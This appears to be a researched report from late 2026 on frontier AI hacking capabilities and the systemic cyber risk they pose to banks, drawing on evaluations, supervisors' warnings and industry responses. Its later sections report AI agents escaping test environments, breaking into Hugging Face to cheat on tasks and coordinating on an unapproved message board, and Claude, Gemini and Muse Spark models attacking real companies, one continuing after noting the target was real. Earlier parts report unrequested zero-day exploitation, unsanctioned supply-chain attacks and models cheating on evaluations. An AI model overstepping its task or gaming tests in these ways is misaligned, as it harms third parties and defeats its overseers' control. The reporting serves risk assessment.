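A simulated network can be unrealistic in ways its builders don't notice. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, worked with OpenAI to try GPT-6 Astra on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware instead. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra also found several zero-days. One, in a widely used database system, let the model run its own commands on the database server, the sort of flaw a bank would worry about.

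Irregular had sorted the challenges by how hard it expected them to be. Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones, 39 per cent of the hard ones and none in the highest category, "Elite". It did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, which suggests that human experts are not very good at guessing what an AI will find difficult.

OpenAI went further than Irregular. *Path to Astra* (2026), which OpenAI published on 1 September, rated the model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first time the company had given any model that rating. A model meets the threshold if it can either develop working zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets from start to finish, given only a general goal.

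Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". The two assessments are hard to reconcile completely, but they probably differ partly because "hardened" has no fixed meaning. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break out of a hardened browser's sandbox, the barrier that keeps a web page away from the rest of the computer, and take full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user's account. Irregular's browser challenge had the sandbox switched off. But OpenAI's published examples cover one browser and one operating system, and its first condition requires "many" critical systems. The company may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have preferred to be cautious. Because of the rating, OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened safeguards.

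In OpenAI's own testing, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known vulnerabilities. OpenAI suspected that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 flaws that had become public more recently. Astra scored 39 per cent on that version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The lower score is the better guide to how Astra would do against a newly disclosed flaw. It still isn't reassuring, because an attacker who can exploit two in five newly disclosed serious browser flaws doesn't need to exploit the rest. During this test Astra also found and used two zero-days that nobody had asked for.

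### Models that go beyond their task

Fournes spoke both of people who attack with AI and of AIs "behaving badly". Tests have also examined the second danger, but their results conflict.

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI built a simulation in which models faced extremely hard hacking tasks and could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. With its safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56 per cent of the tests. GPT-6 Astra never did, and OpenAI called it the company's most aligned model to date. Four weeks later, AISI reported that Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models in AISI's own simulations. A supply-chain attack compromises software or a service that the real target relies on.

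Both findings can be true, because AISI looked at a different kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI designed its test around one past incident and had already worked on getting the model to respect security restrictions, so the test may mostly confirm that the company fixed the problem it knew about. AISI's result is more worrying for banks, since they depend on software they did not write.

In July, AISI also examined its cyber evaluations and found cheating in all of them. This makes high scores harder to interpret, because a model that reaches the answer by a shortcut in the test has not shown that it can do the task. It has still shown some ingenuity, though, and an attacker would also be willing to use a shortcut.

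### What a successful attack costs

AI companies charge by the token, so the price of these attacks can be estimated. Mythos cost $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. A run of 100 million tokens on "The Last Ones" would therefore cost $2,500 if every token were input and $12,500 if every token were output. A run that mixed the two could cost $5,000 to $10,000.

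If each run succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker needs 1/*p* runs on average, so the expected cost of one success is the cost of a run divided by *p*. With three successes in ten runs, at $5,000 to $10,000 per run, each success costs about $17,000 to $33,000 on average.

These list-price figures are probably much too high, because an agent resends the same material to the model at every step, and companies charge far less for text the model has recently processed. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a 100-million-token run on Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. Opus's list prices were a fifth of Mythos's, so a similar run on Mythos would have cost about $425. The table uses that estimate.

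| Model | Range | Cost per run | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | about $425 | 3 of 10 | about $1,400 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | about $425 | 6 of 10 | about $700 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | $429 (median) | 11 of 11 | about $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | $168 (median) | 12 of 12 | about $168 |

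AISI estimates that "The Last Ones" takes 20 hours of expert work, which would cost $2,000 at an assumed $100 an hour. Mythos was therefore not dramatically cheaper than a person in April. By November, a better model was getting through a harder network for a tenth of that $2,000.

A run cost AISI an estimated $46 on the open-weight model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4-Pro. Both models fell well short of finishing "The Last Ones". GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 for the first 11 steps and then stalled. These prices cover only tokens, which makes cheap models look even cheaper. Pricing a complete attack at $50 or $100 from such figures ignores the success rate, and if that rate is zero, paying for more runs will not produce a success.

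The run in which Mythos found the OpenBSD vulnerability cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that they could not know in advance which run would succeed. They paid for a thousand runs, which cost just under $20,000 in total. Those runs also produced several dozen other findings, so the average cost per finding was a few hundred dollars.

These results don't account for the consequences of being caught. A failed attempt on a test range only uses up tokens, but one at a bank might alert the security staff, who could close the route for good. The attacker's next attempt would then no longer have the same chance of success.

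### Where "within months" could come from

Anadolu's article gives no reason for the claim that attacks on banks could come within months. The claim may be based on how far the best open-weight models, which attackers can run without anyone's permission, lag behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, AISI found that GLM-5.2, released in June, performed about as well on the narrow tasks as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, GLM-5.2 was level with Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI therefore estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind on hacking, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

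Mythos was announced on 7 April, so a delay of four to seven months would have ended between 7 August and 7 November, at least two days before Fournes's interview appeared. If the delay had held, a model as good at hacking as Mythos would already have been free to download when he spoke.

There is no good public evidence that any open-weight model had reached Mythos's level. The strongest candidate in the summer was the Chinese model Kimi K3. AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it in July and found that it trailed the leading American closed models. AISI's list of publications up to late October contains no test that puts any open-weight model at Mythos's level. Such a model may exist without a published test, and AISI thinks its methods slightly underestimate what open-weight models can do. But AISI had also warned that its estimate did not predict whether they would repeat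 the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 had made, and that caution now looks justified.

Haigh puts the delay at four to six months and expects open-weight models to match Astra's hacking ability during 2027, according to Help Net Security. Removing their safeguards would take little effort. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's tasks, and the testers got round this by asking again.

The speed of progress is another possible source. AISI estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes 80 per cent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would take. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, this was 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months, or growing almost threefold a year. By February 2026 it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos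 and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

AISI can't say by how much, because its narrow tasks are too easy to show the limit of Mythos's ability. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and Mythos completed all six every time. The trend is good reason to expect models to hack much better within months, but it can't be used to predict when an attack will happen.

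The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had also given a time frame of months in a joint statement on AI and cyber risk on 22 June. Like the AI executives who made similar forecasts, the agencies were responding to models that AISI had already tested, so their statement isn't a separate measurement.

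### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, less than a month after the interview, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent them. Banks use it for nearly everything they do online.

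These weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, unlike the vulnerabilities discussed so far, which were mistakes in particular programs that a maker can correct with a patch. A program that uses an affected method is exposed even if its programmers made no mistake, and the remedy is to replace the method wherever it occurs. Both companies now want to finish replacing the affected methods in their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

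The companies said that the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards of the US standards body NIST, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. They did not name the affected methods, so outsiders can't tell which of a bank's systems would need attention. They also did not explain how much of the work the models did and how much the researchers did. The US National Security Agency, however, called the discoveries, together with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information, as CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement* reports.

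The claim "not an immediate threat" is plausible while only two companies and some governments know the details. It is less reassuring over a longer period, because two teams found weaknesses independently within a few months, and a third could do the same. The companies acknowledge this when they say that American laboratories are not the only ones. But the announcement does not support a forecast that criminals will use these weaknesses against banks within months.

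### Whether the best hackers are AIs

Fournes's claim is close to the truth for finding flaws in software and turning them into exploits. People had examined OpenBSD and the video software for decades without finding the flaws that Mythos found. Zero Energy is closer to a direct comparison. According to Diario TI, NCSC specialists reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, and the models then found one in every completed run. This is not quite fair to the specialists, who reviewed a design and did not spend 15 hours attacking the finished network. A proper contest would give the best human teams the same network and goal and a similar budget. AISI has published no such result for Zero Energy, and even its figure of 20 hours for "The Last Ones" is an estimate.

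AI is also faster and cheaper than human experts, and it can make more attempts at once. A criminal who could hire only one expert may be able to afford a hundred runs of an AI model.

Irregular separately tested how well models stay hidden. GPT-6 Astra succeeded 52 per cent of the time, against 51 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 100 per cent on Irregular's tests of network attacks and of finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The newer model was much better than Sol at attacking systems but hardly better at avoiding notice. Intruders usually need to go unnoticed for a while to steal money from a bank, but those who only want to stop it working can succeed even if they are noticed at the end, provided that the defenders react too slowly.

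AISI's results on "The Last Ones", "Cooling Tower" and Zero Energy do not show how well a model gets into a network from outside, or what it does when a security team tries to remove it. AISI plans to test an outside starting point in the next version of Zero Energy. None of the three ranges simulates a bank. No laboratory or government has published a test of whether an agent that controls a bank's office network can also reach its payment systems, get a false payment past the checks on it, or keep the bank from restoring its records.

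## Summer 2026: how an attack could spread from one bank to many

The hacking tests measured what an AI model can do to one network. In summer 2026, financial supervisors examined what happens to other banks after a successful attack. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) published a warning and a longer note in July. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which central banks own, published papers in July and September. On 31 August, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities from 24 countries and jurisdictions, released a letter from its chair, Andrew Bailey, to the finance ministers and central bank governors of the G20.

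Systemic risk is the risk that trouble at some firms impairs the whole financial system. In *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026), the ESRB announced that it had raised its assessment of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June. On 26 November, its board ranked cyber risk as the greatest systemic threat to the EU's financial system, according to *ESRB*, a Greek news report by newmoney.

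Bailey's letter was a little less alarming than the headlines about it. The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses 'most immediate concern'* presents AI-driven cyber risk as the most immediate concern for the global financial system. In the FSB's (2026) summary, the phrase appears in a passage on frontier models and seems to rank cyber risk against other dangers of AI. Bailey was also worried about government debt, private credit and high share prices.

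These bodies share people and evidence. Bailey is also governor of the Bank of England, the BIS hosts the FSB's secretariat, and both the ESRB and the BIS economists rely on AISI's tests to judge what the models can do. The supervisors add knowledge of how banks depend on each other.

### A bank that has money but cannot pay

A bank with plenty of capital and cash can still be unable to make payments if its computers are down. In his speech *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI*, Elderson (2026), vice-chair of the ECB's supervisory board, cites a 2023 ransomware attack on the New York branch of the Industrial and Commercial Bank of China, the world's largest bank by assets. The attack disrupted settlement of US government bond trades. To meet its obligations, the bank reportedly sent a courier across Manhattan with a USB stick.

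Settlement is when money and securities change hands. It happens in financial market infrastructure, the shared systems banks use to make, clear and settle payments and trades. If one bank can't settle, others that were counting on its money may have trouble making their own payments, even though nobody has attacked them. A failure of the infrastructure itself would be worse, because banks can't easily switch to another system. The ESRB calls these systems particularly vulnerable for that reason in its longer July note, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026).

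Until now, most cyber incidents in finance have stayed local. The ESRB says this is because attacks rarely succeeded and seldom overlapped, and a coordinated attack on many firms took a lot of time and money. It argues that AI could change each of these conditions.

### From weeks to hours

Banks' security procedures depend on a time buffer, the interval between the discovery of a vulnerability and its use by attackers, in which defenders can patch it. By convention, a researcher who finds a serious flaw tells the software's maker privately and often gives it up to 90 days to prepare a patch. Even after the flaw is published, often only a theoretical description or a demonstration is available at first. Experts used to need days or weeks to turn that into an exploit that worked against a particular bank.

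A frontier model can do this work in minutes or hours, as the ESRB stated in its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026). According to the longer note, the time between the first use of an exploit and its automated use against everyone with the flaw has also shrunk, from weeks to hours. This second interval probably matters more to most banks, because a bank that is not among the first victims can learn from those that are, if it has time.

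The 90 days are a courtesy between researchers and software makers, and AI doesn't directly shorten them. But waiting was safe only because few other people were likely to find the same flaw in the meantime. When a researcher can find a flaw using AI, an attacker can use a similar model to find it too.

Once a patch is released, the race that Hultquist described begins, as attackers work backwards from the patch to an exploit. The ESRB fears an "unpatchable" window, in which a firm would have to develop, test and install a patch faster than attackers can build an exploit. A bank that cannot patch in time needs some other protection, such as disconnecting the affected system until the patch is installed.

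The ESRB acknowledges that supervisors' testing rules cause some of the delay, but defends the rules because they keep the systems stable.

By the end of August, there was more evidence that models could exploit flaws this quickly than evidence that attackers were doing it on a large scale. Companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches, but The Record reported that nobody had yet seen widespread exploitation of the newly disclosed flaws. The ESRB had also admitted that it had limited data on how people used frontier models.

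Slow patching was already doing harm, though. Crisanto and colleagues cite figures from the telecoms company Verizon, which reported that exploited vulnerabilities had become the most common way into a victim's systems. They accounted for 31 per cent of breaches, and stolen login details for 13 per cent. Organisations fully fixed only 26 per cent of the critical vulnerabilities on a US government list in 2025, down from 38 per cent the year before. These figures cover organisations in general, and banks may do better.

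### A queue of unfixed flaws

New vulnerabilities are also appearing faster. *A Mythos moment?*, the July BIS paper by Aldasoro, Auer and colleagues (2026), counted the critical vulnerabilities in a public US database, defined as those scoring at least nine out of ten on a standard scale. Flaws score highly when they are easy to exploit, require no special access and could do severe damage, such as letting an attacker take full control of a machine remotely. The database gained about seven critical vulnerabilities a day in 2018–21, ten a day in 2022–25 and almost 20 a day between 1 April and 18 May 2026.

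Mythos and similar models may explain some of the latest jump, but Aldasoro and colleagues warn that the count also depends on how much software exists and how many people are looking for flaws in it. The most recent figure covers only seven weeks.

Doubling the number of flaws can more than double a bank's problem. Suppose one in 20 published critical flaws is in software that a bank uses, and the bank can safely fix five a week.

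| | Old rate | New rate |
|---|---|---|
| Critical flaws published per day | 10 | 20 |
| Critical flaws published per week | 70 | 140 |
| Flaws that concern the bank, per week | 3.5 | 7 |
| Flaws the bank can fix per week | 5 | 5 |
| Growth of the queue per week | none | 2 |
| Unfixed flaws after 26 weeks | 0 | 52 |

The bank can fix all the flaws it receives as long as no more than about 14 are published a day. It had spare capacity at the old rate, but at the new rate it falls behind by two flaws a week.

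Only the publication rates come from real data, and the table rounds "almost 20" up to 20. The one-in-20 share and the five fixes a week are invented. The example also assumes that flaws arrive evenly, that each takes the same effort to fix, and that the bank starts with no queue and doesn't hire anyone or buy better tools. The result depends heavily on these assumptions. If only one flaw in 40 concerned the bank, for example, it would have no queue even at the new rate.

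If the bank fixes flaws in the order they arrive, one that arrives at the end of the half-year will wait more than ten weeks. All 52 flaws in the queue are public, so attackers can look them up. Even if the bank then raised its capacity to nine fixes a week, it would need another 26 weeks to clear the queue.

A bank would fix the most dangerous flaws first. It assesses each flaw's severity, the likelihood that someone will exploit it, its probable effect on the bank's own systems and the risk of the fix. The ESRB expects this assessment to become a bottleneck because someone has to do it for every flaw. Sorting also helps less when a large share of the flaws are critical. The less serious ones stay open for longer, and a frontier model can combine several of them into a serious attack.

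### Outages that banks cause themselves

A bank can shorten its queue by testing patches less, but this risks an outage. The ESRB expects some banks to have to choose between that risk and leaving known flaws open.

Its example of what can go wrong is the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024. The ESRB calls this the largest operational incident in history, with estimated losses of more than $5 billion for the 500 largest US companies alone. It shows how much damage a bad update can do without any attacker, although the failure started at a supplier and not with a bank rushing its own patches.

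The same invented bank could install patches faster by skipping tests, but it would risk more outages. Suppose one in 1,000 tested patches brings down an important service, compared with one in 100 untested patches. If the bank tests everything, it installs five patches a week, or 130 in half a year, and can expect about 0.13 outages in that time, or roughly one every four years. If it stops testing, it installs all seven a week, or 182 in half a year, and can expect nearly two outages. Whether this is worse than having 52 open flaws depends on how many of them an attacker would use, which the bank can't know.

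In November, the ESRB's board was still warning that faster patching could cause frequent service interruptions, according to newmoney. The Institute of International Finance, an industry association, has argued that supervisors should accept more planned downtime as responsible security practice, Crisanto and colleagues report. That seems sensible, since a bank that expects criticism for every hour of downtime will put off patches it should install.

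### Shared suppliers

So far, each bank's problems have been separate. The ESRB distinguishes between systematic risk, where attackers hit many firms independently, and systemic risk, where the attacks together impair the financial system. A problem at one supplier can disrupt many banks on the same day if they all depend on it.

Suppose three banks each have a 1 per cent chance of an outage on a given day. If their outages are unrelated, the chance that all three fail is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. If every outage comes from a supplier that all three use, the chance is one in a hundred, which is 10,000 times higher even though each bank is as reliable as before.

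A real outage followed this pattern on 20 October 2026, when a failure at Google Cloud in London disrupted card payments, transfers and cash withdrawals at the financial app Revolut, as well as services at several other institutions. The chair of the Single Resolution Board, the EU authority that deals with failing banks, described it a week later in the FSB's *Strengthening the crisis-preparedness community in an interconnected world*. The speech treats the outage as an ordinary technical failure, but an attacker who brought down the same provider could cause similar disruption.

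Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks* quotes Bailey's letter, which warned of damage to confidence across the system, "especially due to highly concentrated third-party service providers". Concentration also has advantages, since a large cloud company can probably afford better security than most of its customers. Moving to one may therefore make each bank safer day to day, but make the worst attacks more damaging for all of them.

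EU law requires most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. The ESRB thinks these registers will help but points out that they may miss the suppliers' own suppliers, including the small open-source components in many products. Some firms don't have to keep one. A supervisor could therefore have every register and still not know that half the banks in a country depend on the same piece of code.

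The companies that make frontier models are becoming shared suppliers too. A bank that uses one company's model to find its own flaws loses part of its defence if that company has an outage or a government restricts access. Anthropic cut off its foreign customers' access to its two most advanced models from 12 June to 1 July 2026 because of a US export control directive. Australia's banking regulator calls this "sovereign access" risk, according to Crisanto and colleagues.

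### When depositors lose confidence

A bank lends out or invests most of its depositors' money, so it can't repay everyone at once. This works as long as few people want their money back at the same time. The ESRB fears that repeated or simultaneous disruptions, even temporary ones, would make banks look fragile and lead people to move money to places they consider safer, possibly abroad.

Such reactions, which the ESRB calls irrational, may be sensible for an individual. Someone who thinks their bank could be offline next week loses little by keeping some money elsewhere. This becomes a problem when many customers of the same bank do it at once, and digital banking lets them do it within hours.

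Lost or altered records would be more frightening than an app outage. The Record reports that Britain's National Risk Register describes a worst case in which attackers overwrite data held by financial infrastructure. Restoring the systems could take years, and people might withdraw their money because they no longer trusted their balances.

Damaged records would also make a run harder to stop. In the FSB speech, the chair of the Single Resolution Board describes a bank that is losing deposits while nobody can say with confidence how much cash it has left. The authorities must then decide whether the bank is failing. Its position may get worse while they wait for reliable data, but if they act too soon they may close a sound bank.

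Public lending can keep a failing bank running while the authorities restore confidence, but many countries' arrangements for this are incomplete. An FSB review found that only four of 19 jurisdictions fully met the international standard on funding for failing banks, and the EU's banking union was not among the four.

This is the least tested part of the supervisors' argument. None of the real incidents they describe, from the ransomware attack in New York to the Revolut outage, led to a bank run. An outage may even delay a run, because customers can't move money through an app that isn't working. The withdrawals might begin when the service returns, or at other banks whose customers think their bank will be next.

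### Three hypothetical attacks

The ESRB ends its note with three invented scenarios in order of severity. In the first, organised criminals and state-linked hackers obtain frontier models and use them to steal from smaller banks, other financial firms and crypto companies. Most banks lose little, but the authorities have to take over one bank. Several crypto companies suffer catastrophic damage, and some go bankrupt. The larger effects come from lost confidence. Customers of small banks move their deposits to large ones, rating agencies downgrade the small banks, and more money leaves.

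The second scenario is about espionage. A few governments keep the best models to themselves, and their intelligence services gain hidden access to most large EU banks and financial authorities within three months. The banks notice anomalies but generally dismiss them as noise. Payments continue as normal. Over the years, foreign competitors use the stolen information to anticipate EU banks' plans and take business from them.

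The third scenario is the only one in which the financial system stops working properly. A hostile state uses a frontier model to break into payment, clearing and settlement systems, while Western intelligence services wrongly expect the state to attack military and energy targets.

When the state fears that the model will leak anyway, it attacks early, spreads false stories to frighten the public and passes the model to criminals and activists, who join the attack. The backup arrangements are overwhelmed, and the EU's financial sector suffers severe and lasting damage.

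The third scenario comes closest to what Fournes described to Anadolu, an attack that reaches beyond single companies to systems that whole societies use. But all three scenarios involve misuse, and none includes unintended autonomous action, the second of his two dangers. The ESRB published them before OpenAI admitted, later in July, that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

The ESRB offers its scenarios "without any implied likelihood" and says they are not predictions, so they can't support an estimate of 50 per cent or any other figure. They are more useful for showing how much has to go wrong. The first requires only thieves with a good AI model, while the third requires a state that wants to disrupt the system, hidden access to several well-protected networks and backup arrangements that fail together.

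The scenarios also assume that EU defenders lack comparable models, which was partly out of date when the note appeared. The ESRB wrote that Anthropic had withdrawn access from everyone outside the United States, but the US government had lifted the export control on 1 July. Before the restriction, Anthropic had extended its programme for defenders to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. Crisanto and colleagues list the payment network Swift and the EU's cybersecurity agency among those with access.

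### What supervisors tell banks to do

Crisanto and colleagues compared how authorities in 11 jurisdictions responded and found that most were asking banks to do familiar things faster. The ECB took the same view in its July letter to bank chief executives. According to Mondaq's *ECB Requires Significant Institutions To Address AI-enabled Cybersecurity Threats*, the ECB's position is that AI creates no entirely new kinds of risk but increases the speed and scale of existing ones, and that this change is permanent.

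The first step is faster patching. A British group of banks and authorities expects the time for fixing a flaw to fall from weeks to days, and in some cases to hours. Australia's markets regulator also wants firms to reduce the number of places where an attacker could get in, which would leave fewer flaws to patch.

Supervisors stress recovery almost as much, because they expect some attacks to succeed. Bailey wants banks to be able to restore critical systems and data from "bare metal", which means rebuilding them on empty machines. This is the right preparation for an attack that overwrites records, provided the attacker hasn't also reached the backups. Hong Kong's monetary authority has told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed.

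Exercises are meant to test whether these preparations work. Aldasoro and colleagues recommend that the exercises include a break-in through a supplier's software and give defenders less time than before. Bailey asked banks and technology providers to prepare for simultaneous disruption at several firms, which a bank can't rehearse properly by itself.

Aldasoro and colleagues also give an economic reason for cooperation. A bank that finds a flaw in widely used software pays for the whole search, but every other user shares the benefit, so banks will tend to search less than would be best for the system. Singapore and Japan have set up groups in which authorities and banks exchange information, and the United States is creating a clearing house to coordinate finding and patching flaws.

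### What ING does

Daniele Tonella, chief technology officer of the Dutch bank ING, said in a July 2025 interview that real break-ins often result from long chains of small oversights (Ciobanu, 2025, *ING's CTO Daniele Tonella on fraud, cybersecurity, and the future of banking*). He said the main task was to stay disciplined about patching, access controls and the separation of systems, in order to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile.

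By 2 December 2026 Tonella thought frontier models were "accelerating massively" the speed at which attackers could target any institution, according to PYMNTS's *ING Warns of Massive Acceleration in AI Attacks on Banks* (2026). ING was concentrating on segregating its systems and accepted that this might delay new features for customers. It also switches systems off at the first sign of trouble, because it considers an intrusion worse than losing a service for a few hours.

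Segregation still makes sense, but cost alone may no longer deter attackers. If an attempt costs a few hundred dollars in computing, as in the recent tests, a defence that stops 99 of 100 attempts raises the average cost of a success only to tens of thousands of dollars. A successful theft from a bank could bring in far more. Segregation probably helps more by giving security staff extra chances to notice the intruder than by making attacks more expensive.

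Switching systems off is a reasonable choice for one bank, though the outage can last longer than a few hours. The French bank BRED deliberately shut down its online banking and app after an attack on 1 December and began to restore access on 3 December, Khaleej Times reports. But if a warning about shared software led a dozen banks to do the same on one morning, the shutdowns would cause a simultaneous outage. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities think disruption could spread to the wider economy if it lasts several days or affects several institutions at once, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

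The Singaporean bank OCBC also plans for attacks that succeed. Its head of operations and technology, Praveen Raina, calls them a matter of time in UA.News' *OCBC technology chief says cyberattacks are a matter of time*. OCBC uses AI in its defence because people can't respond as fast as AI agents attack. It also trains with other firms, pays outside researchers who report flaws, and has a team that imitates real attackers.

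### Why defenders may gain in the long run

The ESRB expects frontier models to eventually help defenders more than attackers, as it says earlier technologies did. In its warning, it expects the defensive benefits to arrive gradually "over the next few years", with elevated risk until then.

The comparison with earlier technologies is a weak argument by itself. A stronger one is that a flaw needs to be found and patched only once to protect everyone who installs the patch. If models find old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, fewer will remain. Firefox's monthly security fixes rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos, which may be the start of that process. Aldasoro and colleagues leave open whether the pace will fall as the flaws run out or stay high because each new model finds more.

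They also think cheaper tools may favour attackers even if defenders adopt them just as fast, because an attacker needs only one way in. This argument, like PauseAI's version of it, holds better for the first entry into a network than for the later steps.

The gains will probably be uneven as well. The designers of banks' older systems often gave little thought to security, and some banks depend on open-source projects that can't produce patches as fast as models find flaws. Small banks are at a further disadvantage because many security costs, such as software licences and specialist staff, don't shrink in proportion to a bank's size. The average bank could become safer while the weakest become more exposed, and the ESRB warns that the weakest link may affect the stability of the whole system.

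Crisanto and colleagues report that the Bank of England thinks the outcome depends on how much further the technology improves, how quickly attackers get access to frontier models and how quickly firms find and fix their flaws. Banks can act on the last of these but have little influence over the other two.

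## July to December 2026: real break-ins and what part AI played

The ESRB's scenarios all began with people who wanted to rob, spy on or disrupt someone. In the month it published them, AI agents broke into a company that nobody had told them to attack. Similar cases came to light at three other AI developers by September. Investigators also confirmed that criminals and spies were using agents on purpose.

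### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. On 16 July it announced that it had found an intruder in some of the computers behind its live service. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was a system of AI agents that had worked over a weekend and left a log of more than 17,000 events. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials (passwords and digital keys). The company found no sign that anyone had tampered with the models it offers the public. It reported the break-in to the police but did not know who was behind it or which AI model the intruder used.

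Five days later, in a statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said the agents were its own. They ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and on a more capable prototype that was never meant for release. OpenAI had been testing the models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with their usual refusals reduced. The models got out of the test environment, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and went there to cheat on the tasks.

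The damage was small for such a deep intrusion. Hugging Face said in a later statement, quoted in The Western Journal's *AI-Powered Cyber Attacks Could Soon Devastate the Banking System*, that the only customer content accessed was five datasets that seemed to be connected to hacking tests. The agents also got into four accounts on four other services. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI shut the prototype down and tightened its controls, accepting slower research as a result.

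The case looked worse after OpenAI published a technical report alongside an outside review on 26 August. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack, and about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved message board, according to Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that the behaviour had begun in May, more than two months before the break-in. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the break-in.

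Semafor's *OpenAI hack shows emergent AI risks* (2026) adds that agents justified the "sacrifice" of individual agents for the good of the "collective". Such phrases are common in the human writing that language models learn from, so the message board is better evidence of a problem. It shows that the agents coordinated in a way their developers had not planned, and that the developers did not stop it for weeks.

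Hugging Face's staff also had trouble using AI to analyse the attack log. The commercial models they tried first refused, because the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, the open-weight model that AISI had tested in July, and finished in hours what would usually take days. A bank that plans to rely on a commercial model in an emergency should check beforehand that the model will do this work.

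### Anthropic, Meta and Google

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which Claude had broken into real organisations. Even a failure this rare becomes likely when a company runs so many tests.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases, the earliest from April. In each, the instructions wrongly told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which provided the test environments.

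In the first case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the invented target, and got into a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 put a harmful software package on a public site, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and Claude then used that company's credentials to get further in. In the third, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

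Each model reacted differently to signs that its target was real. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 wrote in its reasoning that the system was real and continued anyway. Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package would be "NOT okay" on the real internet, but concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The research model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. Anthropic finds this somewhat reassuring because the research model was the newest, but admits that three separate incidents are not an experiment. It is less reassuring that neither of the two victims Anthropic had managed to contact had noticed anything.

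On 5 August, Meta said its model Muse Spark 1.1 had exploited a vulnerability at another company during a test. The model had internet access because of an error by Irregular, which was running the test. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) cites a report by The Information that the model also altered the victim's internal systems. Meta did not name the victim, which The Western Journal wrongly identifies as Irregular.

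On 18 September Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May, during another test by Irregular. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that Gemini guessed a password in one case and used publicly available login details in the other two. Google said Gemini stopped each time before doing further damage. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google had seen no need to announce the break-ins because its safety checks had worked as intended.

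ETV Bharat also reports that Anthropic has since disclosed a fourth incident of its own. One of Anthropic's three models did stop itself, so the contrast between Gemini and Claude on this point is only partly right.

Irregular told Reuters that the incident at Meta was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" as the one at Anthropic, and it said much the same about Google's. The three incidents are better counted as one mistake at one supplier that affected several customers, which is the pattern supervisors fear in banking.

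### Whether the agents acted independently

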